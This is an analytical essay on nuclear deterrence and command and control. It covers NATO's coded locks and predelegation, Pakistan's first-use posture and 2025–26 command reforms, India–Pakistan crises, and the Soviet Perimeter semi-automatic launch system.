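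Nuclear powers may have sent weapons to the allies in most danger, such as West Germany. If so, equal rates of attack on allies with and without the weapons would hide some benefit. Attacks on allies of nuclear powers are also rare, which makes a small additional effect hard to detect. Both points weaken the conclusion that the weapons add nothing, but neither is evidence that they help.

The study also tests only part of Schelling's argument. It compares countries with and without foreign nuclear weapons, but it doesn't compare weapons near a front line with weapons far behind it. A bomb in a guarded vault at a distant airbase creates much less pressure to use it before it is lost than a nuclear artillery shell in the path of an army does. So the findings are stronger evidence against the claim that stationed weapons signal commitment than against the claim that they create risk.

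### The Baltic states and Belarus

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO agreed to station a multinational battle group of about 1,200 troops in each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Some observers called this "deterrence by trip wire". A RAND war game in 2016 found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast warned in 2021 that NATO would then have few feasible options and might not want to start a larger war.

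The Baltic governments came to share this worry. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Estonian prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that NATO planned to let Russia overrun Estonia and to liberate it only after 180 days. At a summit in Madrid that month, NATO agreed to enlarge its battle groups to brigades where needed. A Canadian-led brigade has been in Latvia since 2024. Germany set up a brigade in Lithuania in 2025 and plans to expand it to about 5,000 people by the end of 2027. Britain leads a battle group in Estonia and keeps more troops at home, ready to reinforce it.

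NATO is moving from a tripwire towards forces that can slow an attack, as Reiter and Poast recommended. The larger forces still work partly as a tripwire, because an attacker would have to kill soldiers from many countries. Uncrewed forces could add firepower, but destroying them would not create the same pressure to respond.

Russia is now in something like NATO's old position. Pollack pointed out in 2017 that NATO had become stronger than Russia in conventional forces, which gave Russia reason to consider limited nuclear use. He saw the same logic in North Korea and in Pakistan, which has built the short-range Nasr missile to deter an Indian invasion.

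President Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which borders Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. He said in June that the first warheads had arrived and that Russia would keep control of them. The Belarusian leader, Alexander Lukashenko, has since spoken of dozens of warheads. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found new construction consistent with nuclear storage at a depot near Asipovichy, but no conclusive evidence of warheads there. In December 2025, Lukashenko announced that Russia's Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads, had also arrived.

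If the warheads are in Belarus, a NATO ground attack could threaten them early and pressure Russian commanders to use them. But Russia already had nuclear-capable missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, so the deployment adds less risk than it might seem. Fuhrmann and Sechser's findings suggest that the weapons will add little to the protection Belarus already gets from its alliance with Russia. Russia made that commitment more explicit in November 2024, when its revised nuclear doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatened Belarus's sovereignty or territory.

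## Coded locks on NATO's nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States said it controlled its nuclear weapons in Europe, as Russia has said of its weapons in Belarus, but members of Congress who visited the bases found little real control. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962. Schelling's argument implies that loose control was part of what made forward weapons frightening. If so, the locks should have reduced NATO's leverage.

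### Token custody

American law did not let the president give nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote in July 1962 that this would require a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses of Congress (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*). Americans therefore had to keep custody of each weapon until it was needed, even if an ally owned the aircraft or rocket that would carry it. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents, West Germany and Italy at first accepted the weapons without asking when or how they might be used.

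In late 1960, a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected NATO's nuclear sites. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, later discussed the trip in a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Holifield said the United States had "just a token custody" of the weapons and had for practical purposes handed them over (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). Allied aircraft stood on runways with American bombs on board. Holifield worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris.

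The visitors also worried that an enemy with conventional weapons might overrun units near the border while they waited for the supreme commander's permission to fire. These two worries make up the always/never dilemma, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when a proper order comes and never work otherwise. A device that prevents unauthorised firing can also malfunction when the order comes. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough.

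### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. The weapons laboratories soon began work on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes two presidential memoranda from April 1961, one on preventing unauthorised use of the weapons in Europe and one on how NATO's supreme commander would order their use.

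The Berlin crisis that summer made the problem more pressing. Declassified papers reprinted by OpEdNews show that on August 31 Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control. They also quote an official named Pender, who had the impression from planning papers that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allied forces until there were plans to install locks, according to the National Security Archive.

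Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and the advice behind it, from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner set out five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American forces. It would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

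The device became known as a permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without a code held by higher authority. An earlier name, "prescribed action link", had sounded too restrictive to the military. In Wiesner's plan, most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. For those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. The plan included no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry far forward. The weapons nearest the front, the most likely to be overrun, would therefore have the simplest protection or none.

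Later locks gave the centre finer control. Steven Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, describes models with microprocessors that disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Different codes can arm different groups of weapons, so a government can release a few and keep the rest locked. These improvements came slowly, even though the National Security Council had put the programme ahead of almost everything else in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and that half of all the locks in 1981 were mechanical combination locks.

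### What the locks took away from the threat

Wiesner listed four aims that a lock might serve. One, which he left out of his review, was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control. The other three were to protect against particular dangers.

| Danger | When it arises | What Wiesner expected of the 1962 locks |
|---|---|---|
| A deranged individual uses a weapon | At any time | Probably decisive protection |
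| American or allied troops use a weapon without permission | In high tension or combat | They would certainly deter it |
| An organised group or foreign power seizes a weapon and uses it | At any time | Incomplete protection, until a weapon could destroy itself when someone tampered with it |

The first and third dangers are mostly standing risk, so NATO lost little leverage by reducing them. The second is mostly conditional risk, because troops are most likely to fire without permission when an attack threatens their weapons.

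Wiesner answered worries about readiness by pointing out that commanders could send the code wherever they could send an order to fire, and that they needed such a link anyway to have any control. A unit that would have waited for an order therefore loses little by having to wait for a code as well. The lock mainly stops units that would have fired without an order, and the possibility of such firing made up much of the chance in Schelling's threat.

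With the numbers from the simple model, the Soviet Union gives way if the risk of disaster from defiance is above 4.8%. Suppose an attack carries a 6% risk, all of it from units that fire on their own. If locks prevent a quarter of those cases, the risk falls to 4.5% and the attack becomes worthwhile.

But Wiesner assured Kennedy that headquarters at any level could hold the codes and, in an emergency, release them to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as one without a lock. A government could keep weapons locked in peacetime and release the codes as an attack developed, which would remove much of the standing risk and restore the conditional risk. This is a substantial benefit, because even a small standing risk does the threatener a lot of harm.

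A system of coded locks works only if the codes arrive in time. Lemnitzer told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that American troops might find their weapons useless because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. A government that releases the codes early to avoid this gives up the protection of the locks during the most dangerous part of a crisis. The Soviet Union also could not watch a code being sent as it could watch troops moving, so NATO might have raised the risk without Moscow noticing.

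### Generals, allies and the case for control

Lemnitzer accepted that the locks were useful for weapons in allied hands. The Joint Chiefs objected to a hurried programme for weapons that only Americans could reach, because it might in effect disarm their own forces. Holifield agreed. He had wanted protection against saboteurs and mutinous colonels, and thought locks on American ships would cause needless delay.

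Some of the resistance was personal. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals considered Kennedy young, inexperienced and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin thinks they were mistaken, since the original worry was about host countries and overrun bases. But they were partly right, because Wiesner's list included unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces".

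Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, draws the general lesson from nuclear safeguards that measures protecting a commander's control are easy to adopt, while measures constraining the commander meet resistance. A lock on a NATO bomb both protected the president's control and constrained the generals.

According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then put tactical weapons nearer the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. If so, the locks' effect on Schelling's threat is harder to judge, because each locked weapon was less likely to go off without permission, but more weapons could be placed where an attack would reach them early.

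Locks also made it easier to keep the weapons in Europe. American officials felt that withholding the warheads would seem like bad faith because they had already supplied allies with the aircraft and missiles. Some members of Congress saw those warheads as a step towards proliferation. The locks gave Kennedy a way to satisfy both groups, and he had held back weapons until plans for the locks were under way. Holifield said the president's advisers stressed that locking the American weapons too avoided singling out the allies. Some allies wanted more than equal treatment. The Italian government asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, but the locks did not give it that control because the Americans held the codes.

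Tighter control arguably also made deliberate use more believable. In July 1961 Kennedy read Schelling's paper on Berlin, which advised choosing nuclear targets for the impression they would make. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's ideas, quotes the paper as saying that success would depend on "how well we manage the level of risk". According to Bundy, the paper made a deep impression on Kennedy. A leader who wants to use three weapons as a signal has to be sure that nobody fires a fourth, so Schelling's plan for Berlin needed the kind of control that a lock provides, even though his wider theory relied on the possibility of losing control.

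Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, thought the plan would fail even with perfect control. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would then use twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything. Locks could help an American president stop at three, but they had no effect on the Soviet reply. Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war, and if they meant it, the ability to fire exactly three weapons was of little use.

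### Permission in advance

While Kennedy was adding locks, he left in place secret orders that gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. This practice, called predelegation, is part of delegative command, in which the centre gives commanders in the field the authority and ability to launch, whereas locks are part of assertive command, in which the centre keeps both.

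In 1956, President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons against attacking bombers, and in late 1959 he approved broader instructions for a few top commanders. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that the instructions applied when a commander could not reach the president in time. They covered major attacks on American forces abroad, whether nuclear or not. If the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

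According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower allowed a commander in Europe to strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was also under attack. He did not want lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army, to receive the same authority without his approval. Delegation within these limits would have made a first nuclear shot in Europe more likely without making all-out war automatic, which is close to what Schelling's series of tripwires requires.

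The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces how later presidents handled the predelegation orders. In January 1961, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a Russian attack might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the orders stand through the Berlin and Cuban crises. By January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide. The next year he still recommended renewing the instructions, and President Johnson did so.

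Johnson made a larger change in October 1968. Burr (2012) found in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the plan until then was to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. People would have carried out the response, but it would have been nearly automatic. Johnson's advisers called the plan dangerous, and he replaced it with orders that allowed a limited strike on the right country and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer turned analyst, indicates that some predelegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Whether any remains is not public.

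Locks and predelegation could work together or conflict, depending on who held the codes. If the commander in Europe held them, the locks stopped only that commander's subordinates. If Washington held them, the commander might have had permission to fire but no way to do so.

Predelegation created the kind of uncertainty that Schelling described, but presidents kept it secret. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons, and Johnson denied that they had any. The existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders may have suspected them, since any nuclear power has to plan for the death of its leader. But Johnson's denial suggests that the instructions were not meant to frighten the Soviets. Their main purpose was to make sure that someone could still respond after an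 attack on Washington.

### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A dispute about missiles in the United States shows how hard it can be to know whether a lock works. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair reported that McNamara believed he had installed effective locks on the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Blair claimed that the Air Force set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The military told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also described a system in which launch centres did not store the codes, as Commonplace Facts (2020) recounts.

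Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A manual in force in 1973 instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. An official history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order. The Air Force wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, so it needed a technical safeguard to replace that person's oversight.

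The history is strong evidence for Blair's main point, because the Air Force could not have removed the code in 1977 if it had not been there. The description the Air Force gave Congress fits the system as it was after that change. The evidence that the switches stayed at zero during an actual launch sequence is a little less direct, since it rests on the missing checklist step and the memories of Blair and other crew members. The Air Force has not withdrawn its denial.

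Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of a 1962 directive from Kennedy, but this part of his charge is weaker because the directive, Memorandum 160, covered only weapons in NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still putting off a decision about Minuteman in August 1963. The dispute also provides no evidence about the codes on the weapons in Europe.

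### Did Soviet leaders notice?

Soviet leaders knew about the locks by 1971 at the latest, because the United States offered them the technology that year. According to Bellovin, they declined and said they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The armed forces, the KGB and a political officer shared control of Soviet weapons. The exchange is evidence that Soviet officials took the risk of unauthorised use in their own forces seriously. It does not show whether they thought NATO's weapons had become less dangerous to attack.

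Soviet behaviour also does not show whether deterrence depended on the risk of unauthorised firing. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe before or after the locks were introduced. If that risk had been essential, Soviet leaders might have become bolder as the locks spread, but there was no new crisis over Berlin on the scale of 1961. However, the locks spread over many years, NATO's conventional forces were changing, and both sides had become more cautious after the Cuban missile crisis. The locks may even have reassured Soviet leaders, who were very afraid of nuclear weapons in German hands. Soviet estimates, from before and after the locks, of how likely a NATO unit was to fire without orders would be much better evidence than the absence of a war.

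## Pakistan's first-use posture and delegated launch authority

Pakistan is in much the same position as NATO during the Cold War. Its leaders believe their conventional forces are weaker than India's, and they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first. India promises not to use them first, although its policy allows a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, estimates that each country has roughly 160 to 180 warheads. Rakesh Sood is a former Indian diplomat, so his account of the crises between the two countries is best read alongside a Pakistani one.

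### Three nuclear postures

The political scientist Vipin Narang argues that deterrence depends on how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons, not merely on owning them. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang 2009) distinguishes three postures among regional powers, the nuclear states other than the two superpowers.

| Posture | The threat | What it requires | Narang's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic | To prepare nuclear weapons unless a powerful friend steps in | A few weapons and a patron who wants to prevent their use | Pakistan before 1998 |
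| Assured retaliation | To answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons | Weapons that survive the attack | India |
| Asymmetric escalation | To use nuclear weapons early against a conventional attack | Weapons that are usable while the battle is going on | Pakistan since 1998, France |

If a state has a posture of assured retaliation and enough of its weapons survive an attack, its leaders can spend hours or days assembling them and deciding what to do. A state that threatens to stop an armoured advance with nuclear weapons has to be able to fire them before the advance succeeds, while the enemy is bombing its roads, headquarters and radio links. Its leaders therefore have reason to send weapons into the field early and to decide beforehand who may fire them if contact is lost.

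Assertive and delegative command differ by degree, because a government can give its commanders complete weapons, the codes to arm them and permission to fire them at different times. As with the codes for NATO's locks, the later it hands these over, the more of the danger arises only if the enemy attacks.

Delegation may also make the threat of early use more believable. Sood writes that India does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, so Pakistani leaders who used a nuclear weapon against an Indian tank column would have to expect nuclear retaliation against their country. India may doubt that they would give that order, but it would have less reason to expect restraint if a commander about to be overrun could fire without one. Asymmetric escalation is mainly a threat of deliberate use, and delegation would add a chance of use that Pakistan's leaders did not order.

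### Who controls Pakistan's weapons

Pakistan announced its National Command Authority in February 2000. An ordinance described in Dawn's *President to head Command Authority* gives this body "complete command and control" over the development and use of nuclear weapons. Its members included the foreign, defence and interior ministers and the heads of the armed services. The president originally chaired it, and the prime minister does now. The Strategic Plans Division is its secretariat and manages the stockpile.

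The army had the most influence long before the law was written. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan 2019), Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, traces the system's growth over four decades. In an earlier chapter, he explains that power shifted back and forth between presidents and prime ministers, which let the army chief become the arbiter of national security policy.

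The Nasr, a missile with a range of 70 km, raises the question of delegation most sharply. After India took more than a month to mobilise in 2001–02, Indian strategists discussed a plan called Cold Start, in which brigade-sized forces would quickly make shallow attacks into Pakistan. Indian officials denied adopting it, but Pakistan used it to justify the Nasr and a policy of "full spectrum deterrence", which means deterring attacks at every level, from a limited incursion to a nuclear strike. Because the Nasr's range is so short, its launcher has to be close to the fighting, where the crew may feel pressure to use the missile before losing it.

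Pakistani officials insist that control would stay at the centre, and an article in Asia Times describes the system as "assertive, centralized". In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026), Moeed Yusuf, Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and Rizwan Zeb write that India and Pakistan both keep their deterrents "recessed", so either would have to take several preparatory steps before using a weapon. They know of no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any crisis they studied.

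Narang doubts that Pakistan can keep the weapons this secure and still make its threat credible. In his Belfer Center policy brief, *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, he warns that the posture creates serious risks of theft and of accidental or unauthorised use, above all in a crisis with India. The two positions are compatible if control is tight in peacetime and loosens in a war.

| Question | What the public record shows | What outsiders infer |
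|---|---|---|
| Who authorises use? | The National Command Authority | The army chief's view would be decisive |
| How ready are the weapons? | Officials describe several steps before use | Pakistan stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime |
| Do they have locks? | Officials have said that they have code locks | Codes might go out with the weapons in a crisis |
| Can field commanders fire on their own? | No published order allows it | Some would receive permission in a war |

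The case for expecting delegation is reasonable but indirect. It is based on what the posture seems to need and on what NATO did when it had a similar problem. Pakistan could instead have built a posture that would partly fail in a war because some Nasr units would never receive a launch order.

### Five crises

Since 1998, when India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, attacks on Indian territory or Indian-held Kashmir have repeatedly led to confrontations between them. The Line of Control mentioned in the table divides Kashmir between the two countries.

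| Crisis | How it began | What India did | Pakistan's nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on India's side of the line | Fought to retake them but did not cross the line | A warning about "any weapon in our arsenal" and disputed reports of missile preparations |
| 2001–02 | Militants attacked India's parliament and later an army camp | Mobilised about 800,000 troops but did not attack | Stated red lines, missile tests and warnings from President Musharraf |
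| 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri | Sent five teams across the line for one night | None, according to Sood |
| 2019 | A car bomber killed more than 40 paramilitaries at Pulwama | Bombed Balakot, in Pakistan proper | A publicised meeting of the National Command Authority |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Struck nine sites, then nine airfields | Reports of a meeting of the Authority, which did not take place |

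In the Kargil conflict, India decided on May 24 to use aircraft but keep them on its own side of the Line of Control, so that nobody would mistake this for escalation. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, made his first vague nuclear allusion three days later, and the foreign secretary issued a warning on May 30. These signals came too late to explain India's original decision, though Pakistan's nuclear tests the year before may have influenced it. Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, later said American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons. Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, and India each denied having moved any.

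India also had unusually good evidence that Pakistan's civilian leaders were not in control. It had intercepted calls between Musharraf and a senior general that showed the army had planned the operation, and it came to suspect that Sharif did not know the full story. India still sent Sharif the transcripts, showed them to other governments and kept fighting until Pakistan's troops were gone, which suggests that a loss of control was not its main fear.

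The 2001–02 crisis is better evidence that nuclear weapons restrained India. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said that he and his colleagues were fairly certain Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if they crossed the border. He thought actual use "uncertain, perhaps doubtful", but expected "an all-out war". So he was worried about deliberate threats and about escalation. The second worry is close to Schelling's argument about limited war, but Mishra did not mention officers who might fire without permission.

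Nuclear weapons were not the only restraint. Pakistan's troops were based nearer the border and reached their positions before India's reserves did, so India lost the chance to attack quickly. The United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and pressed both sides to stop.

During this crisis, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai meant to reassure people who feared early use. But he did not define "a large part", so India could not know how far it could safely advance. This resembles Schelling's slope with no visible edge, except that India had to guess what Pakistani leaders would decide.

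India also held back after militants killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008. Sood found that some Indian officials attributed this restraint to Pakistan's first-use policy, while others thought India lacked the means to hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders. The crisis included a real example of the mischief on Schelling's list when a prisoner in Pakistan telephoned President Asif Zardari, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened an attack. Pakistan's military took extra precautions, and hours passed before US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice confirmed the call was a hoax.

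In 2016 India changed its approach and sent soldiers on a raid into Pakistani-controlled territory. Pakistan had already announced full spectrum deterrence, but this did not prevent the raid. The soldiers returned before dawn, and India's director of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that the operation was over. Pakistan denied that it had happened, which spared its leaders from having to respond.

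The air strike on Balakot in 2019 was the first Indian attack on Pakistan proper since 1971. Pakistan believed the type of aircraft India used could carry nuclear weapons, and its leaders had to wait until morning to find out what had been hit. The next day, Pakistan sent aircraft over the Line of Control and captured an Indian pilot. Its military spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the country's nuclear authority, saying, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means."

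According to US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, American diplomats needed several hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. India's high commissioner in Pakistan, Ajay Bisaria, later said that India had readied nine missiles, which it did not fire. Yusuf and Zeb credit full spectrum deterrence for India's restraint. But by February 28 Pakistan had promised to release the pilot, so India may have got what it wanted. The danger that one side would misread the other seems to have been real, and it threatened both.

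The fighting in May 2025 was the most extensive of these crises after Kargil, yet Sood found almost no nuclear signalling, as did Yusuf and Zeb. India used missiles and drones, sent no troops across the border, and told Pakistan after the first strikes that it would not strike again unless Pakistan escalated. Three days later India was bombing airfields across Pakistan. One was at Chaklala, in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. A strike there could have damaged the communications that central control depends on, whether or not India intended it.

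US Vice President JD Vance called the war "none of our business" on May 8. He changed course within about a day, after Washington picked up what officials called "alarming intelligence" and heard that Pakistan had scheduled a meeting of the National Command Authority. The fear of a wider war thus affected the United States most visibly. A Pakistani threat that brings in Washington works more like Narang's catalytic posture than like asymmetric escalation. Yusuf and Zeb similarly describe Pakistan's signals as crisis diplomacy aimed largely at the Americans.

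India seems to have looked for attacks that carry little risk of nuclear war. In the simple model, a target that would gain 5 by acting and lose 100 in a disaster accepts a risk of up to 4.8%. For an armoured advance that would gain 10, it accepts up to 9.1%. If a short missile strike carries a 1% risk and the advance carries 15%, India will launch the strike but not the advance. These risk figures are invented, but they fit the pattern since 2016. The crises don't establish whether the Nasr works, because Pakistan built it to stop a ground invasion and India has not attempted one.

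None of the five crises provides good evidence that India held back because it feared an unauthorised launch. Indian officials might have kept such a fear to themselves, but they have talked openly about their fear of deliberate escalation.

### Does asymmetric escalation deter better?

Narang tested his theory statistically in an article, *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013), and then in a 2014 book. In the article, he objects that earlier studies treated all nuclear states as equivalent. He compared their postures instead and found that asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, while the other two postures did much less to deter them.

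The comparison rests on only two cases of asymmetric escalation, France and Pakistan. France had powerful allies between itself and the Soviet Union, so its safety may owe little to its posture. Pakistan's change of posture in 1998 is an imperfect natural experiment. India kept the same posture throughout, but both countries also tested nuclear weapons openly that year, and three years later the war in Afghanistan gave the United States a new reason to prevent a war between India and Pakistan.

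In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, critics of Narang's explanation for how states choose a posture argued that a state's security situation accounts for most of his cases and that civil-military relations add little. If so, this also matters for the statistics, because the dangers that lead a state to choose a posture may themselves affect how often others attack it.

More recent events count against the strongest version of the finding. Narang wrote in a policy brief that the posture had apparently deterred Indian conventional retaliation since 1998, but India has retaliated three times since the brief, with more force each time. The posture may still deter a large invasion.

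Pakistan's posture may also encourage smaller conflicts. Narang himself described a "vicious circle" in which militants based in Pakistan could attack Indian cities because the posture shielded them. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reports that a pair of states becomes more than ten times as likely to have a militarised dispute when it moves from nuclear instability to nuclear stability. This finding fits the stability–instability paradox that Powell's model produces, although it does not test Narang's postures, and militarised disputes range from threats to open fighting.

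In *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, Shaw worried that Narang's argument could lead other states to adopt more aggressive postures. Narang agreed in his reply to the roundtable, calling the policy implications "disturbing" because states might copy a posture that seems to work despite its higher risk of inadvertent nuclear use.

### The command changes since 2025

Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment, passed in November 2025, also made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, Chief of Defence Forces, with authority over the navy and air force. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, whose holder had overseen the nuclear forces. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that Munir will have full command over the Strategic Plans Division.

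Pakistan's nuclear forces now come under a National Strategic Command, led by a four-star army general (South Asian Voices). Under a bill published by the National Assembly, the prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation. General Syed Aamer Raza became the first commander on July 27, 2026 (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office as the first Commander National Strategic*, 2026). The commander reports through the army's chain of command (European Union Agency for Asylum).

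Two laws followed in August 2026. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) replaces the old chairman with the army chief throughout the law on the nuclear authority and makes the new strategic commander a member. It does not change who chairs the authority or mention delegation. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of the armed forces and oversight of matters with "strategic implications", and it overrides any conflicting law. On paper, a committee under the prime minister still decides on nuclear use, but the general who commands the forces has gained a broad power that might compete with the committee's.

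Commentators disagree about how much the amendment matters. An Indian critic in The Wire concluded that it fully centralised nuclear authority in Munir. A reply in The News accused other critics of "nuclear alarmism". Since army chiefs already dominated nuclear policy, the amendment probably changes the law more than the practice. But it does remove a senior officer outside the army chief's command who could have objected to an order.

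The reforms concentrate power at the top, but they do not show whether commanders in the field could launch nuclear weapons on their own. An army chief who can issue orders quickly through one chain may see less need to delegate. But a system that depends so heavily on one person needs a plan for that person's death, especially after India's strike on Rawalpindi. The new laws do not set out such a plan, but if one passes authority down the army's chain of command, the reforms could make wartime delegation easier.

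Pakistan also announced an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, for conventional missiles such as the Fatah series it had fired at India that May. If these missiles let Pakistan answer Indian strikes without nuclear weapons, its leaders will have less reason to send Nasr launchers forward or let their crews fire without orders. But both kinds of missile travel on trucks and may operate in the same areas, so Indian forces hunting for Fatah launchers could destroy a Nasr unit by mistake. Pakistan might take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

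## Semi-automatic nuclear launch systems

A state that lets only a few people order a nuclear launch may be unable to retaliate if an attack kills them. The Soviet Union faced this problem long before Pakistan did. American presidents had dealt with it by secretly giving some generals advance permission to launch. According to Blair (2014), Soviet leaders could not accept such predelegation because their political culture required control from the top. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and built a system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, that could order retaliation after their deaths.

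Perimeter was a semi-automatic system, one that performs some steps towards the use of force by itself and leaves at least one to a person. Its designers automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of the launch order. Witnesses disagree about whether the decision to launch was also automated.

### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how leaders could change this in a crisis. If the early-warning system reported an attack, an officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command. This command made it possible to transmit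 a launch order and gave a reserve command post conditional permission to issue one. It did not commit anyone to retaliate, so leaders could send it fairly readily.

The reserve post could issue the order only if two more conditions held. Sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory from signs such as tremors, light, radiation and air pressure. Communications equipment had to confirm that the post had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Authority then passed to the officers on duty. A Daily Kos account (2009) puts three or four of them in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions a single man.

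Perimeter's command rockets would then fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Russian arsenal. Missiles in silos could take off without any action by their crews. Blair (1993) recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the Soviets rehearsed this on November 13, 1984. A command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed the order to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both flights, but they looked like an unremarkable test.

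| Step | Who or what performs it | Can a person stop the process here? |
|---|---|---|
| Send the preliminary command | Political and military leaders | Yes, by not sending it |
| Detect nuclear explosions | Sensors | No |
| Confirm the loss of contact | Communications equipment | Only if surviving leaders can restore contact |
| Order the launch | Duty officers, in most accounts | Yes, by refusing |
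| Broadcast the order and codes | Command rockets | No |
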